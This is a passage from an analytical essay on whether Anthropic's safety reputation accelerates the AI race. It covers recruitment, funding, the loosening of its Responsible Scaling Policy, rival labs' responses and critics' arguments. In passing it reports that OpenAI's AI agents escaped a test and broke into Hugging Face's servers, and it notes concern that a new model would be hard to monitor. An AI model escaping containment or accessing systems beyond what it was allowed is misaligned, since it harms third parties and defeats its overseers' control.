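One of them was Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Amodei had given him the impression that the company was committed to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen also spoke to Amodei, in October 2022, and came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard.

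An Anthropic researcher disagreed, saying that before he joined he had understood the company's plan to be vaguer: to think carefully about each release and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He said the Responsible Scaling Policy had since made the plan more explicit, and allowed Anthropic to build and release stronger models as long as the company met its own safety conditions. Nobody has pointed to a public promise to stay behind the frontier. But an investor could reasonably rely on what the chief executive told him in private, and several well-informed people seem to have formed the same mistaken belief.

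By contrast, Anthropic told investors in a fundraising presentation, later leaked, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company that believed this would have a strong reason to compete for the lead.

The dispute matters here because a reputation for staying behind the frontier is the kind most likely to attract people who would refuse to join a race. Nobody knows how many of them joined or invested on that understanding, but anyone who did was contributing work or money to a faster race than they had agreed to.

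It is less clear that Claude 3 itself sped anything up. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, and Claude 3 was only slightly better. One observer at the time doubted that OpenAI would release its next model sooner in response. He thought rivals might learn something from Claude 3's results, but guessed that this would bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. Three months would still be a large effect for a single release.

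### Critics who say Anthropic sped up the race

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". Much of his case concerns what they did at OpenAI. Drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company, he describes how Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while other researchers preferred to scale up gradually. At the time, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large.

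Amodei had a safety reason for wanting bigger models. His team was developing a method for teaching AI what people want by having them judge its answers, which required a model that could hold a meaningful conversation. Ellen says this work helped make ChatGPT possible, and also blames the team for publishing its research on scaling, which showed competitors what to do. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, though executives at Google and Meta did not fully commit until after ChatGPT.

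Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. If he is right, and a small group was responsible for much of that speedup, the calculation with 400 average researchers badly underestimates what the right recruits can do. But other companies already had what they needed, including Google, which invented the type of model GPT-3 uses. Ellen replies that nobody else was willing to train such a model on so much text. He also says he set out to make the case against Anthropic, not to give a balanced account.

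His evidence is more about safety-minded researchers than about Anthropic's reputation, because the founders did their most influential work on scaling before the company existed. Anthropic's reputation helped them raise the money to continue.

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until late summer 2026, first on teaching models to use computers and then as the leader of a team that built research tools. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company has significantly sped up the AI race by pushing the frontier forward, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

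According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh joined after Claude 3 came out, so the early part of this history is secondhand, but it fits what Moskovitz and Branwen had understood. The letter attributes the change to the company's trust in itself, since almost any step that keeps Anthropic ahead seems justified if you believe it is more likely than its rivals to do good.

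Zarkesh worries even more that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made it harder for developers and governments to agree to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would be a rise in enmity, which increases the risk in every version. The frontier would also advance sooner than it would with an agreement, which could delay it by far more than a few hundred researchers could speed it up.

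The letter is valuable because Zarkesh had a senior job at Anthropic and gives the company much credit, including for delaying its next model. But Zarkesh does not estimate how much time has been lost to the race, or how far Chinese developers would have got without distillation.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei accepts part of the criticism, conceding that being ahead speeds up the field. He adds that a race to the top works best for the leading company, which can pull others upwards with more force. He calls this a real tension and admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in dealing with it. Anthropic had already warned in a 2023 document that research meant to improve safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but the concession is still significant from a chief executive within days of selling shares to the public. It settles the direction of the effect, at least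 for a leading company, but not its size. Amodei was also writing about Anthropic's position in the race, whatever had put it there, and not about the people its reputation attracts.

### Will recruits still matter when AI does the research?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a piece of work when it does most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

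IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. A model may be a poor judge of its own contribution, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact level.

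If AI systems can replace researchers, each human recruit soon matters less. If the frontier's 10,000 people work alongside AI that does as much as another 10,000, the 400 recruits add 2% to the total labour instead of 4%, and save about two and a half weeks over five years. If the AI does as much as 90,000 people, the recruits save about half a week.

The result is different if some tasks still need a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, with AI able to do a growing share of them. Once AI does the coding quickly and cheaply, progress may depend on how fast people can do the remaining tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run. Adding 4% more people to those tasks could speed up research by nearly 4%. Human recruits would then become more valuable as automation spreads, until AI could do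 the last of their tasks and adding people suddenly no longer sped up research.

Anthropic's figures fit this second picture for now, because people still take part in all the work. But the share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the period when recruits matter most could be short.

Money will stay important for longer than recruitment. Automated researchers run on computing power, so a developer can add more of them by buying chips. A safety reputation that attracts investors could therefore speed up AI even after recruitment no longer matters. The people who joined early would also still have an effect through the systems they built. If automation has nearly doubled Anthropic's speed, as the METR report suggests, the people who brought it forward by a few months had a much larger effect than a 2% increase in pace.

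### When is the extra speed worth it?

Attracting people and money can reduce the danger from AI even if it brings advanced AI closer, provided that enough of the work ends up in more careful hands. Let r₁ be the risk of a disaster if a careless developer builds the most powerful systems first, and r₂ the risk if a careful one does. Suppose the careful developer's recruits and funding raise its chance of getting there first by g, but leave the world with t fewer months to prepare, and that each lost month adds k to the risk. The careful developer then lowers the total risk only if

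g × (r₁ − r₂) > k × t.

If r₁ is 20%, r₂ is 15% and g is 10 percentage points, the left side is 0.5 percentage points. If each lost month adds 0.2 points, the two sides are equal at two and a half months, or about 11 weeks. The benefit would therefore outweigh the five weeks lost because of the 400 recruits, but not the 24 weeks that might be lost if rivals expanded by 10% in response.

Anyone in this debate can choose numbers that suit their view. Someone who thinks Anthropic is only slightly more careful than OpenAI might set r₂ at 19%. The gain then falls to 0.1 points, and the careful developer does harm if it speeds up AI by more than about two weeks. If the two are equally careful, any acceleration makes things worse.

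The value of a month also depends on how people would use it. Anthropic argues that some dangers will appear only in systems with near-human abilities, so safety researchers can do little about them until such systems exist. On that view, a month lost in 2022 mattered less than a month lost now. But governments need years to pass laws and negotiate treaties, so they could have used the earlier months too.

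The condition is easier to meet when the displacement share is high, because a researcher who moves from a careless developer to a careful one increases g and adds little to t. It is also easier to meet if rivals grow more careful to keep their staff, because a disaster is then less likely even when the careful developer loses.

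## Do rivals become more careful in order to keep their staff?

A careful developer does more good if its success in hiring makes its competitors more careful too. Dario Amodei says he has seen this happen many times. At a 2024 conference, in remarks that Fore quotes, he said he asks new recruits to write to the competitor they turned down and list their reasons for choosing Anthropic. Once five of them have done it, he said, "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing as Anthropic.

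In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls whatever attracted the recruit "practice X". He writes that once a few candidates have mentioned X, other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate this kind of pressure because nobody directs it. But he does not name a rival or a practice in the essay or in the remarks Fore quotes, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

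In his interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky says that a company known for being responsible hires more easily, which forces others to compete with it on responsibility. Those competitors might come up with safety measures the first company had not thought of.

A rival's response should depend on how much the safety practice costs. Suppose each researcher it loses is worth $2 million a year more to it than their replacement. A new research team costing $20 million a year would pay for itself if it helped win back more than ten such researchers, while delaying products at a cost of $1 billion a year would have to win back more than 500. Recruiting pressure should therefore lead rivals to adopt cheap practices, such as research teams and published policies, but do little to make them release models later.

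Karnofsky also expects the cheap measures to spread. He compares them to the promises to use only cage-free eggs that campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy won from grocers and fast-food companies. The companies gave in quickly because the protests were embarrassing and the change was affordable. He guesses that they have kept about half of those promises, perhaps more. If AI developers do no better, a promise made to please recruits has roughly an even chance of being kept.

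Rivals may also misjudge what recruits want. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes Amodei's practice but worries that candidates will praise a safety measure to fit in at Anthropic, leading a rival to overestimate how much that measure matters for hiring. The rival might still adopt it, so the pressure could work even if safety attracts fewer people than it seems to.

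### What would count as proof?

It would be convincing evidence if several employees left a rival because it lacked a particular safety practice, and the rival adopted that practice within months, when no law, scandal or customer demand could explain the change. Internal messages would be stronger evidence. In early emails, OpenAI's founders discussed openness as a recruiting tool. Similar emails about a safety practice would settle the question for that practice, but nobody has published any.

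#### Interpretability teams

Amodei has used interpretability research as an example of a practice that spread this way. But Chris Olah's group was already doing this research at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic, so OpenAI cannot have got the idea from Anthropic's recruits. Losing candidates to Anthropic may have led OpenAI to rebuild the interpretability work it had lost or to spend more on it.

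Interpretability research could also have spread in simpler ways than through hiring pressure. Anthropic publishes its results, and scientists elsewhere can read them and want to join in. Researchers also take the work with them when they leave, as Neel Nanda did when he worked on interpretability at Anthropic and later led a team on it at Google DeepMind. Hiring pressure is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own statement.

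#### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Engineers were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic at the time, and OpenAI used the announcement to invite researchers to apply, so recruitment was one purpose of the team. But Sutskever and Leike had their own reasons for wanting the team, and no public document shows that OpenAI made the promise because it was losing people.

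The change did not last. Both leaders left in May 2024, with Leike complaining of broken promises about resources, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Such a promise attracts applicants immediately but becomes harder to keep later, when other teams want the same chips. A rival under pressure from recruits can therefore gain a good deal by making a promise and breaking it, at least until the people it hired start to leave.

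#### Outside evaluators

The most recent case most closely matches what Amodei describes, because one company clearly copied another. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising the same for OpenAI.

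Altman had other reasons to make that promise. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the incident. Citing *The New York Times*, the office complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of an outside audit and released data on only one week of the agents' activity.

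Then, on 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The terms were not strict, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

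OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It presented the programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House agreement. Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He thinks OpenAI deserves credit for acting when nobody was forcing it to, but he also thinks the programme falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

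The terms of Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI show how a rival can copy a practice while giving up less. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, with limits on what they can see. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

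Anthropic had only just announced this practice when Altman responded, so OpenAI could not yet have lost many candidates over it. He may have wanted to prevent such losses, which would be hard for outsiders to detect. But no effect of hiring has been documented, unlike the Hugging Face incident, the senator's letter and the White House agreement.

### When the critics leave

Careful staff who leave a company can no longer argue with its managers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He warned that the people who care most about quality often leave first. For example, when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people most likely to insist that it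 improve.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom would object to a rushed release. If 100 of these objectors leave for a more careful company, and one in five of their replacements would object, the developer ends up with 120 objectors. Losing 100 people puts pressure on the developer to be more careful, but it also reduces internal opposition by 40%. In his argument, Amodei considers only the pressure.

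Exit and voice can also support each other. A researcher with an offer from Anthropic can complain to her managers at OpenAI with less fear for her career, and they have more reason to listen. Amodei's request to new recruits turns exit into a kind of voice, because managers at the rival learn why they lost them. However, someone who turned down a job at OpenAI may never have worked there, so her complaint may be less informed than that of an employee who has seen a safety test go wrong.

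#### OpenAI in 2024

In 2024 OpenAI lost many of its internal critics, including Sutskever, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and several others who had worked on safety or policy. *OpenAI Exodus* describes Sutskever and Leike as the two people, other than Altman and the board, whose departure was the worst sign for how responsibly OpenAI would build advanced AI. Leike, who had complained about safety at OpenAI, joined Anthropic, and OpenAI shut down the team he had led. The recruiting argument predicts nearly the opposite, that OpenAI would become more careful in order to keep its staff.

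Anthropic was only partly responsible for this loss. Sutskever started his own company, and others left without joining a frontier developer, so OpenAI would have lost much of its internal opposition even if Anthropic had not existed.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risk. By then, OpenAI had dropped its threat to take back shares after journalists revealed it. In this case, departures changed OpenAI's conduct, but only after they became a public scandal, and the change concerned employees' rights more than the safety of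 its models.

#### The dismissals of October 2026

A company can also dismiss its critics. At the start of October 2026, days after the White House agreement, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

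OpenAI says the three broke its rules. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

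The three researchers deny that they did anything to deserve dismissal, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

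In a joint letter, they also denied telling The Information about worries that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, would be hard to monitor. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies. They feared that abrupt dismissals would frighten their former colleagues into silence, and that OpenAI might use the affair to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

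Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without exposing more confidential information, and the researchers have reputations to protect. In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team over an alleged leak. By his account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a document with outside researchers for comment. Safety researchers often need to exchange ideas with people outside the company, so strict confidentiality rules may affect them more than other staff, even when managers don't intend to silence anyone.

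If OpenAI had been very afraid of losing safety researchers, it would have had a strong reason not to quarrel so publicly with three of them. It either considered the breaches serious enough to accept the damage or expected the damage to be small. One of the researchers' fears did not come true, since OpenAI included METR among the four evaluators it chose six weeks later. It is much harder to tell whether others at the company now keep quiet.

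### Pressure from people who stay

The clearest example of staff forcing a frontier developer to change course had little to do with caution. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The threat was enough to bring him back within days, and hardly anyone had to move. The episode shows that researchers can have great power over their employer, but may use it to reinstate a chief executive whom some of the company's safety staff distrusted.

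Employees of frontier developers took a gentler approach in July 2026, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing development. They did not ask their own employers to slow down, and wrote that each company faced intense pressure not to do so alone.

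Company leaders also signed, including Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An employee risked little by signing something her own boss had signed, so her signature is weak evidence that she would give up pay or resign over safety. The low risk also helps explain why so many people were willing to sign.

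The letter shows that not everyone who worries about AI had moved to the most careful company. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

These views are some evidence against Karnofsky's claim, made a year earlier, that too many of the people building AI have no wish to slow down. Some senior researchers at OpenAI, Google and Meta evidently want at least the option. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. But a company gives up much less by asking for the tools to slow down than by using them, so we can't tell from the letter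 how many would accept a slowdown.

This kind of pressure works better when concerned staff are spread across many companies. A statement signed only by Anthropic's employees would have looked like an attempt to hold back its competitors. Recruiting pressure works by moving concerned staff to one company, so the more it succeeds, the harder it becomes to organise another such letter.

### Adler's objection

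Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reports that he called the race to build artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble". A few months later, Adler (2025), in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, accepted that competition can make AI companies somewhat safer but argued that depending on it is dangerous.

His best example of competition working involves customers. When a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, its users complain and the company hurries to fix it. Once one developer finds a solution, the others are under pressure to match it. This works because users notice the problem, but they are much less likely to notice that a company has skipped a test for whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

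Adler's main objection, which he calls the adoption problem, is that every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices, and competition ensures only that some of them improve. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 10% chance. The total risk is about 13.5%. If competition halves the risk at the four careful companies, the total falls only to 11.8%. Halving it at the fifth alone would lower the total to 8.7%.

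Competition for staff is especially unlikely to make the fifth company more careful. A developer loses nothing when safety-minded researchers go elsewhere if it doesn't want them, or if it recruits in a country where few people would consider moving to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the most pressure because they compete with Anthropic for the same people, and both already had safety teams.

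The spread of safety frameworks supports Adler. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, so the practice did spread widely. Anthropic often cites its Responsible Scaling Policy as proof that others will follow a good example, but Adler points out that Meta did not publish a framework until 17 months after Anthropic did. Hiring pressure may have mattered even less than that delay suggests, because Meta had promised governments a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta met the deadline by a few days. That promise explains Meta's timing better than the loss of recruits does.

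Adler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top is enough. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, and Amodei has since proposed a federal law. They all want what Adler calls "lifting up the floor", rules that also bind the least careful developer.

Voluntary safety practices could make binding rules more or less likely. Legislators can more easily require a practice of every company once one company has shown that it is affordable. But a company can also adopt a mild version to satisfy recruits and the public while opposing a stricter legal requirement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including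 Massachusetts. The article appeared three days before Altman promised to let outside evaluators in voluntarily.

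## What happened to hiring and funding when Anthropic loosened its commitments?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was to stop developing more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. It raised more money in the next nine months than in its whole previous history. Half of its staff in November had been there for less than about nine months, so they joined around the time of the change or later. If the promise had been the main thing attracting people and money, both should have become harder to get after it was dropped.

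The written framework therefore doesn't seem to be the main thing that draws researchers and money to Anthropic. But the old promise was weaker than many people thought, and in the same week Anthropic gave them a new reason to trust the company.

### What the new policy removed and kept

Anthropic had described the older policy as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI found that the new version, 3.0, omits this commitment. The main differences from version 2.2 (May 2025) are below.

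| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop development and release until the required safeguards are ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same or stronger |
| Protecting model weights from hostile governments | Required for more capable future models | Recommended to the whole industry |
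| AI that can automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | Goals for security, monitoring and alignment tests |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not weaken any safeguard it was already using. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures.

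Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

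The policy does not require a delay when a careless rival is close behind. Critics worry most about this situation, and it may be the usual one, since Amodei says the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

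Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. No single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. For example, RAND, an American research institute, considers security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

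GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. The criticism is fair, but it also suggests that the promise was somewhat binding.

### Who had relied on the promise?

The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Its first reaction to the new policy was negative, but it then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. It also thinks Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

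Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real sacrifice to itself. The delays it announced in November may meet that condition, depending on how long they last.

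Mowshowitz collects several accounts of what Anthropic's staff used to say. Evan Hubinger, who now leads its alignment science, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he has lost confidence in the company's word.

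Habryka also argues that the RSP could help recruitment even if few candidates read it, because it made working at Anthropic socially acceptable and friends who worried about AI stopped objecting. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalls that employees first reassured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier, then pointed to the RSP when that stopped being true. If one reassurance can replace another so easily, losing the RSP may do Anthropic little harm as long as it can offer a new one.

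The most direct evidence that the RSP attracted staff comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. When a critic asked whether the company had used its commitments to recruit people concerned about safety, Thomas replied that the RSP "definitely played some role", but that talk of not pushing the frontier was a significantly bigger factor. He regretted any part he had played. He gave no numbers, but he had little to gain from admitting this and knew many of the people involved.

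Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, after its first three main funding rounds, so the policy cannot have attracted the company's earliest investors. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money was the most likely to be new to frontier development, must have had other reasons to invest, such as the founders' reputation and stated purpose. Critics can blame only Anthropic's general safety positioning for attracting that money.

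### Samin's case against Anthropic's assurances

Mikhail Samin argued in 2025, before the revision, that staff and investors should not rely on what Anthropic's leaders told them. He said that Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who invested in Anthropic's second round, both came away with the impression that the company would not push the frontier. He also said that prospective employees heard the same thing, and that some of them now believe Amodei went back on his word.

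He also accused Anthropic of weakening the RSP without drawing attention to it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anyone can now find both changes, but only in the changelog at the end of the current policy, which is a technical document. Anthropic explains there that capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risk.

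Samin also complained of weak governance, lobbying against strict safety laws, and severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. He concluded that people should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier developer. Some of his evidence comes from anonymous sources. He was also trying to persuade Anthropic's staff to stop doing capabilities work, so he had no reason to dwell on points in the company's favour.

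Anthropic employees had already denied that staying behind the frontier was ever an explicit policy. After the revision, Thomas accepted that he and other staff had made the RSP sound much more binding than it was, and called this "pretty poor judgement". But he maintained that Anthropic follows its published policies while they are in force.

That defence is compatible with much of what Samin says. He had asked employees whether the leadership would keep its promises to them if that meant falling behind in the race. In February Anthropic gave up a promise partly to avoid falling behind. A candidate can learn little about how the company will behave in three years from its record of following policies it can rewrite.

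### The order of events

Anthropic grew in 2026, but the timing of events makes it difficult to compare the months before the revision with the months after it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February, before the revision | Anthropic raises money at a valuation of $380 billion |
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of the RSP |
| Late February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
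| May | Andrej Karpathy joins, and investors value the company at $965 billion |
| June | John Jumper joins |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns |
| 19 November | The company's shares start trading while protesters gather outside its headquarters |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models |

Some people lost confidence before the revision. On 16 February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly left their jobs in the previous week. Counting all departures since early February as effects of the new policy would therefore include resignations that came before it.

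According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could follow early discussions of a similar policy from January 2025, and many had seen drafts for at least three months before its release. Employees who objected strongly could therefore have left in 2025. A sudden change after 24 February is more likely among outsiders, such as candidates and investors, than among employees.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, so someone who joined in August was judging a different version from someone who joined in March.

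### The Pentagon dispute

Within days of weakening a written promise about its future conduct, Anthropic lost government contracts by refusing terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Because the refusal was so costly, it gave candidates evidence of the company's principles that a policy document could not. A researcher who followed both events could reasonably have trusted Anthropic more afterward than before. Even Mowshowitz gave it credit for the refusal, and he puts more hope in a developer that takes a stand now than in one that promises to do so later.

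The refusal may have cost Anthropic less than it first seemed. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, notes that Claude then became the most downloaded app in American app stores, and that it is unclear whether the dispute reduced Anthropic's overall revenue. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on this when it refused, and a signal's strength depends on the loss a company expects when it acts.

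The two events may also have affected different people. The revision concerned catastrophes that future models might cause, while the dispute was about how a government uses current models. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control might have cared much more about the revision, while someone who worries about surveillance might never have heard of the RSP. Total hiring could therefore have risen even if Anthropic became less attractive to the people most afraid of AI.

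### Growth could hide a loss of trust

Suppose a researcher would give up $200,000 a year to work at Anthropic instead of a less careful rival. The revision lowers that amount to $140,000, and the Pentagon dispute raises it to $180,000. Meanwhile, the company's growth leads her to expect an extra $1 million a year from her shares. She is more willing to take the job than she would have been in January, although she trusts Anthropic slightly less, and a count of recruits would not show that loss of trust.

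She is also comparing developers, and the revision gave her no reason to think OpenAI was more careful than before, even if it made Anthropic look worse. She would have a new reason to go elsewhere only if another developer made a stricter promise that she believed, or if she began to consider leaving frontier AI altogether.

It is also hard to tell whether loosening the commitments affected funding. The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue fell from about 60 to 27 in the year before February, while the old promise was still in force, and then to 21 by May. At the February ratio, the company would have been worth about $1.27 trillion in May, roughly $300 billion more than it was. That gap could reflect lost trust, but investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets larger, because it can't keep growing so fast.

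### Coxon joined after the revision

Anthropic's policy revision can't explain Jacob Coxon's resignation, the best-known sign of lost trust in the company. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only four months at Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He must therefore have joined in about May, more than two months after Anthropic published the new policy. He reportedly came for the company's safety reputation, so that reputation could still attract a researcher without the strict promise to pause.

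Coxon worked on pre-training, which is capabilities work. Anthropic's safety reputation drew him from OpenAI, so hiring him did not add anyone to frontier development. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he then left the industry altogether. He left because he was disappointed with both developers.

Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four, so he gave up all of his. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's valuation rose, which makes his warnings easier to believe. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was just as critical of that company.

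Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he feared what would come next, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also complained of what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic at about the same time, made a similar complaint.

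Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Hubinger stayed. He evidently thinks he can do more good inside a company he believes is trying, even without a plan. Bad news about AI safety may give people who reason this way a motive to join Anthropic, because it makes the work seem more urgent. Criticism of the company therefore won't necessarily reduce the number of people who want to work there.

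### How growth changed the company

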